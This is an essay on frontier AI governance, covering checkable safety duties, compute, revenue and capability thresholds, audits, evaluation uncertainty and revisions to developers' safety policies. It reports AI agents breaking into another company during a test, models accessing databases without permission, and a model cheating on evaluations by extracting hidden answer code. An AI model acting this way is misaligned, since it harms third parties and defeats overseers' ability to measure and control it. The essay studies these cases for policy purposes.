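# Measurable Precaution and Auditability in Frontier AI Governance

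## What makes a safety duty checkable

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, company policies and voluntary agreements that address the risks of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Most of it places duties on the companies that develop these models. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, publish a safety policy or report serious incidents. The developer also holds most of the evidence about whether it has met these duties. Auditability is how well an outsider can test a developer's claim against evidence the developer did not select. Measurable precaution means writing a safety duty so that a specified observation shows whether the developer has met it. The phrase is descriptive and does not name an established legal doctrine.

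Safety duties traditionally require people to take reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards whether they did. Lawmakers don't have to foresee every accident, but no one knows in advance what the duty requires. California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises the same problem, although it rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law rather than negligence. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. OpenAI responds that he has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The two sides are now arguing, months after the event, about which safeguards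 were "necessary". Bonta also concedes in his complaint that the full extent of the violations is unknown, which he blames on OpenAI's lack of transparency.

A safety duty might bar a developer from releasing a model until it scores below a specified threshold on a named test. Anyone with the test result and the release date could then tell whether the developer complied, without first deciding what a careful company would have done.

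### The six parts

A duty of this second sort has six parts:

1. a claim, meaning a statement about a particular model or practice that could turn out to be false;
2. a measure, which turns the claim into something a person can observe;
3. a threshold, the level of the measure at which the duty begins;
4. evidence, the records and access that show where the model stands;
5. a checker, someone other than the developer who examines the evidence;
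6. a consequence, which follows if the model is over the line.

Several developers have published something close to a duty not to release a model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for safety risks, collected the wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to that report, OpenAI drew its line at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it would not deploy a model above that line until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Anthropic's policy, as of December 2025, described a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

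The claim that this model does not give that help has to specify which version of the model it covers. METR cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research tool was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats before the company added safeguards (measures that prevent or limit harm from a model's abilities, such as filters on its answers). A claim about the same tool with safeguards is a different claim. If a developer says only "our model is safe", it could mean either version, so an outsider who gets a dangerous answer from one of them has not refuted the claim.

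Checking whether a model "helps" someone make a weapon requires a way to measure help. One option is an uplift trial, in which testers give half of a group of novices the model and the other half ordinary tools, then compare how both halves do on harmless tasks that stand in for steps of weapon-making. Anthropic ran uplift trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, and also tested how far the model could automate the acquisition of a pathogen and how it did on a public set of biology questions. The outcome of an uplift trial can depend on the baseline and on who counts as a novice. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic's example was someone with an undergraduate science degree, and the technology company G42 assumes only introductory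 biology. A model might help one of these people a great deal and another very little, so without an agreed measure, two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The threshold has to be written down before the trial, because the same result can be read in different ways. Suppose 3 of 20 novices finish the tasks without the model and 7 of 20 finish with it. The success rate has more than doubled, from 15 to 35 percent, a rise of 20 percentage points. A rule against releasing any model that doubles the success rate would block this one, but a rule set at a rise of 25 points would allow it. If the developer has written only that a model must not "substantially" raise the success rate, it can choose between these readings after seeing the result. The European Union's Code of Practice, which gives guidance under its AI Act, asks signatories for risk tiers that "are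 measurable". Microsoft's framework deliberately uses qualitative thresholds for now, to keep flexibility while the science of AI risk assessment is young. That is a fair reason, but it leaves an outsider with much less to test.

A checker of the novice trial would want the protocol, the raw scores, and proof that the model tested was the model sold. Public documents seldom include all of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. More evidence is not enough if the developer controls what assessors see. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, it said they would get model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as each evaluation required, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four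 firms*. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI could approve the members of the research teams and choose which of its staff they spoke to. Both accounts may be accurate. A developer that ran three novice trials and handed over only the one with the mildest results, complete with raw data, would pass any inspection of the documents it supplied.

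Someone must also be responsible for checking compliance. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety policies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to uncover breaches. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the think tank Brookings, is more hopeful and describes the law's catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. They can do so only once a case reaches them, and someone must first notice the breach, such as a developer selling a model despite poor test results.

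The consequence in the example is that the developer holds the model back. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve safety policies it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Without such conditions, a developer can report a bad result and still release the model. A consequence that the developer can cancel is not much better. All twelve policies provide for updates, and they should, because tests improve, but a company can use the same provision to loosen a limit as its models approach it. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) reported that a third-party review had found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

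A duty can have all six parts and still be a bad one. The novice trial is a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the thing it stands in for, and a developer can satisfy it while the danger grows in ways the trial does not measure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a choice of how specific to make each requirement. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends beginning mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators lack expertise, and moving toward rules over time, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles. Without that oversight, developers would judge their own compliance, so the case for starting with principles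 depends on the evidence and the checker already being in place.

### Precaution and where it stops

Holding back a model before it has hurt anyone applies the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. Under a standard 1998 formulation, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle in international law now covers dangerous technologies in general, including AI. The standard objection is that the principle has no stopping rule. Ahteensuu (2007) collects the main versions of this objection in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*. Daniel Bodansky argued that the principle cannot serve as a regulatory standard because it does not specify how much caution to take. Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell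 argued that a well-known formulation of it fails to indicate "how much precaution is too much". No AI developer can prove that its model will never help a weapon-maker, so a regulator relying only on the principle could always ask for one more test.

Ahteensuu replies that many legal principles are just as vague, and that guidance and court decisions can make them more specific over the years. This is a good defense of the principle as a general aim of policy, but it is little help to a company that has to decide about a release next month.

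Two thresholds together supply the missing rule. Below the first, the developer has no further duty and may release the model. Above it, the developer must add safeguards, and the second threshold sets how good they must be before release. In the novice trial, the developer could repeat the trial with the safeguards on and release the model if the result falls back under the limit. OpenAI's published wording defines the first threshold fairly clearly, but "sufficiently minimized" leaves the second to OpenAI's judgment.

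Thresholds do not remove Cass Sunstein's harder objection that precautions carry risks of their own, so that the precautionary principle in its strong forms ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A model that helps novices with biology may also help people who develop vaccines, and whoever sets the threshold has to weigh what would be lost by withholding it. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods, so they have to say which risks are small enough to overlook, which brings problems of its own. Setting a threshold does at least move the argument to a time before anyone knows whose product will fall on the wrong side of it.

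### Kinds of checking

An evaluation, such as the novice trial, tests what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. Verification confirms that a specific claim is true, for instance that the developer ran the trial on the version it later sold. An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. An auditor may run evaluations and verify claims, and may also ask whether the safety team had the authority to stop the release. The conclusion deserves less confidence the more the auditor had to take the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how far the auditor had to do so.

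Four parties can check a safety duty: developers, customers, outside bodies and the state. Developers know their systems best, and much of the testing still happens inside their companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026). But developers also want to release the product, which is why Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Customers such as hospitals and ministries can try the product in the setting where they will use it and can decline to buy it, but they see only the product, and few have the expertise to look for rare and severe dangers. Outside bodies such as research groups and audit firms can be free of the developer's interests, but they often see only what the developer agrees to show. Two state bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American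 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### From pledges to documents

Most of what outsiders can read about these matters comes from two kinds of document, both of which owe much to voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced safety commitments from several leading AI companies. According to METR, the first company piloted a safety framework that September. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer says which thresholds it watches and what it will do when a model reaches one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, nine of them with capability thresholds. Lawmakers then adopted safety frameworks too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from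 the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them among four measures that recur in American and international legislation on frontier AI.

The other document is the system card (or model card), which a developer issues with a new model to report its tests and the behaviors and risks it found. The easiest check is to compare the card with the framework, in which the developer made its promises in advance. A reader can see whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether it acted on a threshold it reported crossing. However, the developer wrote both documents, and a test missing from the card may have gone badly or never been run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, called for a "trust but verify" approach that builds on the industry's expertise and adds independent means of verifying its safety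 claims.

Verification became urgent in 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier had now been documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. Governments and companies turned to independent auditors, but Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

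## How a risk is turned into a threshold

The novice trial needed a limit, but nothing in the trial shows whether that limit should be a doubling of the success rate, a rise of 25 percentage points or something else. Whoever sets the limit has to connect it to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Laws and company policies on frontier AI base their thresholds on four quantities: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's capabilities, and the probability and severity of the harm it might cause. The quantities that are easiest for an outsider to check are the least informative about danger.

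### Training compute

Industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, but the legal terms for that category differ in meaning. The best-known laws set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*), and California's is 10^26 (California Legislature, 2025, *Senate Bill No. 53*). A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would exceed only the European threshold.

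Lawmakers have practical reasons for choosing compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that compute correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. California's definition covers a developer that has begun training and intends to exceed the threshold. An outsider would need the training records to confirm the exact figure, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the computing power and energy they consume.

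Compute is only loosely related to harm. Frazier and Reddie (2025) object in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* that small models can do damage in sensitive settings. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out that people can use one general-purpose model in many ways, so rules aimed at the model may miss where the risk arises. Koessler and colleagues consider compute good enough for picking out models to examine more closely, but think it should never determine whether a developer may release one.

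The relation between training compute and capability may also be weakening. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that compute worked well for regulators while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the initial training run, because "scaling laws" let regulators predict roughly how capable the next model would be. California's definition partly addresses this problem by also counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives rewards for good results). A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and cross the threshold. The definition does not count the compute a finished model uses while working on a problem, although a model can often do more when it has more of this compute.

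*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a general account of how rules fail when legislatures write them in terms of a proxy. Careless drafting or an unforeseen change in technology breaks the connection between the proxy and the rule's purpose, and the rule becomes useless or even harmful. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of computers that scored above a set limit for calculating speed, and buyers got around the limit by networking ordinary machines that each fell below it, according to the forum post *Can We Rely on Law*. The post argues that people can always game a rule fixed in advance, but accepts that a regulator of many companies cannot do without such rules.

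One way to keep a threshold from going out of date is to review the definition on a schedule. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who the definitions cover. The department can't change the definitions itself, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

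### Revenue, and the regulation of companies

California's Senate Bill No. 53 puts its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Accountants already know how to check revenue, which indicates what a company can afford but is a poor guide to what its models can do. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it had sold anything. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales took off in January would escape the extra duties until the following January. The legislature conceded part of this problem in the act, which warns that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

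Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier AI statutes to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach has considerable merit. Thieves may steal a model before its release, employees may run an unreleased model inside the company, and managers may overrule the safety team. A duty that applies to the company can cover all of these risks, which a duty that begins when a model goes on sale would miss. The regulator also needs only a short list of companies, and the list stays useful even if compute stops predicting capability.

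But the objections to compute also apply to company size. The small model in a sensitive setting that Frazier and Reddie describe may come from a small company. Wang and colleagues observe that many firms help build and deploy a general-purpose system, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. A rule for large developers would cover the firm that trained a model but might miss the bank that connected it to a payment system. A company's size also can't determine when one of its models needs stronger safeguards. California uses compute and revenue to identify large developers, then requires each one to describe how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds.

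### Capability levels

A capability threshold specifies an ability and requires safeguards for any model that has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model reached High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

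Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, labeled CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, as in the novice trial. CB-2 covers help to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets such a team develop and deploy a novel weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, where a team with only the best AI models of 2023 would have needed one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

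These definitions are much closer to the harm than a count of operations, but much harder to check. Evaluators need access to the model, and even then they have to infer the answer from substitute tasks. Anthropic found this harder than it had expected. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's explanation of an earlier revision, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

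A capability threshold can be defined with numbers and still depend on judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate and automation is a plausible major cause. Under the policy, doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. For example, if developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is 9 times, and doubling the rate would make it 81 times. Someone still has to estimate what the baseline would have been without AI's help.

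On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, but an outsider with access only to the released model would have found no evidence that the company had met the threshold. METR, which had internal data, concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

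Even a perfect capability test would leave out part of the risk. The danger from a model that can help with weapons also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly ask whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm is. They warn that this can make thresholds stricter than they need to be.

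### Tolerated risk

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collected examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these. If a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

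Industries and countries have no agreed risk threshold that AI developers could borrow. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the tolerated probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. A threshold also depends on which hazards it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which looks more than three times as permissive but allows about the same total risk.

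California's definition of catastrophic risk supplies half of a risk threshold. The California Legislature defined it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

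- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's act defines the severity of a catastrophic risk precisely enough for a coroner or an insurer to check after the event, but it defines the probability only as "foreseeable and material". One developer could read that as one in a hundred and another as one in a million, and neither would contradict the act. Developers also differ on which harms count as catastrophic. In its own policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for such things as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and it addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. An incident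 that seriously injured 60 people could meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds in principle but consider them unreliable in practice. A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm to society, so it can't drift from its purpose as a compute threshold can. It also makes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons comparable on one scale. But there is little data from past incidents for estimating risk, and a company that knows the threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper therefore recommends that companies define a tolerated level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It also says that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

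### Deriving a capability threshold

A simple model shows how this works. Every input in it is invented.

- Attempts to make a certain weapon: 20 a year (invented).
- Chance that an attempt succeeds without the AI model: 1 in 100,000 (invented).
- Added risk that society will tolerate from the model: 1 in 1,000 a year (invented).

Let u be the uplift, the factor by which the model multiplies an attempt's chance of success. If u is 1 the model makes no difference, so the added chance per attempt is 0.00001 × (u − 1). With 20 attempts a year, the developer stays within the tolerance if

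20 × 0.00001 × (u − 1) ≤ 0.001

The left side simplifies to 0.0002 × (u − 1), so u − 1 can be at most 5 and u can be at most 6. The capability threshold is therefore a sixfold uplift. (Strictly, the left side gives the expected number of extra successes, but at numbers this small it is almost the same as the probability of one.) The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Invented change | Calculation | Permitted uplift |
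|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0.001 / (20 × 0.00001) | 6 |
| A safeguard denies the model's help to 90% of attempts | 1 + 0.001 / (2 × 0.00001) | 51 |
| The baseline chance is ten times higher, with no safeguard | 1 + 0.001 / (20 × 0.0001) | 1.5 |
| The baseline chance is ten times higher, with the safeguard | 1 + 0.001 / (2 × 0.0001) | 6 |
| The model also doubles the number of attempts to 40 | (0.001 + 0.0002) / (40 × 0.00001) | 3 |

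A tenfold underestimate of the baseline raises the permitted uplift exactly as much as a safeguard that blocks nine attempts in ten. The permitted uplift carries all the uncertainty of the baseline, even though it looks like a fact about the model, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a random group of would-be attackers succeeds. A developer that argued the baseline down from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would raise its own limit from 6 to 51 without building any safeguard.

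The uncertainty matters for the novice trial too. The success rate rose from 15 to 35 percent, an uplift of about 2.3, which is within a limit of 6 but over a limit of 1.5. The trial also measured only one task. If the weapon required three independent steps and the model raised the success rate of each by the same ratio, the uplift for the whole attempt would be about 12.7, which exceeds both limits.

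No single party has all the information the formula needs. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they can do. A developer can therefore supply figures for the uplift and the strength of the safeguard, but has to guess at the number of attempts and the baseline. To make self-serving estimates harder, the paper suggests splitting an attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking separate assessors about each.

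Developers also disagree about which baseline to use. If they compare each new model with a world that already has competitors' models, it looks nearly harmless, since attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies count the models they expect rivals to release, each could use the others' recklessness to justify its own. And if five companies each reached a risk tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the total risk to society would be about 1 in 200.

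*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) turns the trade-off between capability and safeguards into paired thresholds. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a score on a set of tasks, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for the strength of the safeguards. Once a developer has set its risk tolerance, each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator. With the invented inputs above, a model with an uplift of 6 needs no safeguard, one with an uplift of 26 needs a safeguard that blocks 80 percent of attempts, and one with an uplift of 51 needs a safeguard that blocks 90 percent. If the developer can't reach the required level, it must pause development until it can.

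OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" left the decision to the company's judgment, whereas the control indicator sets a number, so an outsider can check two numbers instead of one. But each pair is only as reliable as the risk model that connects its two numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses the same terms to assess developers' policies, therefore asks developers to show why meeting the control threshold would keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to choose tasks whose scores have a clear real-world meaning. Several experts' guesses are probably better than a developer's, but they are no substitute for data.

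### Who may move the threshold

Developers can revise the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of conditional commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have the safeguards ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with what it called "a comprehensive rewrite", which no longer included the commitment to pause.

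Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so they hadn't persuaded other companies or governments to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found the strongest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent. More broadly, it argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

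Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any threshold that a company applies to itself has this problem, because a company facing costlier consequences has more to gain from finding its own test results ambiguous.

The rewrite kept the existing safeguards and divided the rest of the policy into two parts. The first lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, and the second lists what it thinks the whole industry should do but does not commit to doing alone. Protection against theft by state-backed attackers moved into the second part. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote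 researcher at the company. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who counts the rewrite among the company's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Williams and Freund at first reacted in much the same way, and they still fear other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they point out that the commitment to pause was always conditional, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. They came to think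 that an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would break.

That is a fair defense of Anthropic's candor, but it doesn't much help anyone checking the company's compliance. Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had the required safeguards when a model crossed the threshold. The industry recommendations in the new policy mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

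Anthropic issued four more revisions between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. By July, the baseline for doubled progress had changed from the period 2018–2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect, and the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

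A developer can use the same freedom to become stricter. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and delayed the start of training by at least six weeks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented them from doing so.

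California's Senate Bill No. 53 is only a partial answer. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it instead makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the law contains no test of whether that justification is adequate.

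## What tests of a model can and cannot show

Even if a threshold stays fixed, someone has to decide which side of it a model falls on. A safety duty depends on a yes-or-no answer, which a test score does not provide by itself. To reach that answer, a tester chooses a set of tasks, tries to get the model's best performance, marks the results, estimates how much chance could have affected them, and judges what they imply about the threshold. A different choice at any of these steps can change the finding.

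### From a score to a finding

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to judge whether the model met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR used its suite of software tasks, each rated by how long people had taken to complete it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then calculates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

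METR also had to get the model to perform as well as it could. Testers call this elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more tools, more time or extra training. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its actions.

Scoring turned out to be the hard part. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also tried the alternatives:

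| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly have shifted an estimate. Each interval here assumes one scoring rule, so neither covers the uncertainty about which rule is right. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

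METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold. It inferred from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That inference is sensible, but it does not come from METR's own test, and the benchmark scores came from the developer, OpenAI.

A tester can sometimes reach a finding despite a wide interval. METR had earlier put the horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The upper figure is almost five times the lower one, but if both are well below a dangerous level, the tester does not need a more precise estimate.

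Uncertainty in a measurement matters much more when the interval includes the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI progress at twice the baseline rate. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone else could read the same figures as falling just short of it.

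A rule could settle such disputes in advance by specifying which number counts. A result of 1.9 would not trigger a duty that began when the best estimate reached 2, but it could trigger one that began when the upper end of the interval did. Using the upper end causes more false alarms, but it gives the developer a reason to measure more precisely, because a narrower interval is less likely to include the threshold. OpenAI did something similar without a formal rule. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as one reason to strengthen its safeguards urgently. By September 3 the company had concluded that the model did meet it.

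### Why a failure proves so little

If a model breaks into a well-protected system once, without cheating or help, it can break into such systems. If it fails, the tester learns only that it failed with those prompts and tools in the time allowed, and another tester may succeed with the same model the next day. This makes safety hard to demonstrate, because the developer usually wants to show that a model lacks an ability.

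ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, shows how badly a test score can understate a model's ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company. The scores tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any beyond the first.

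ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, faced the same issue with GPT-6 Astra and published results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter.

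Both scores are correct. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is fairer for comparing them. The Provider Adapter is more relevant to a safety threshold because it comes closer to what the model can do with the features its maker built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the most widely repeated comparison mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness. If a law set a limit of 80 percent on this benchmark without naming the harness, Astra would exceed it with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

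A duty that depends on a model failing a test therefore has to specify how much effort the tester must make. It could require the tester to use the best harness available, to spend a stated minimum of time and computing power, and to repeat the test when a better technique appears. These requirements don't prove that the model lacks the ability, but they make it less likely that the model failed only because the tester made too little effort.

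### Tests that models outgrow

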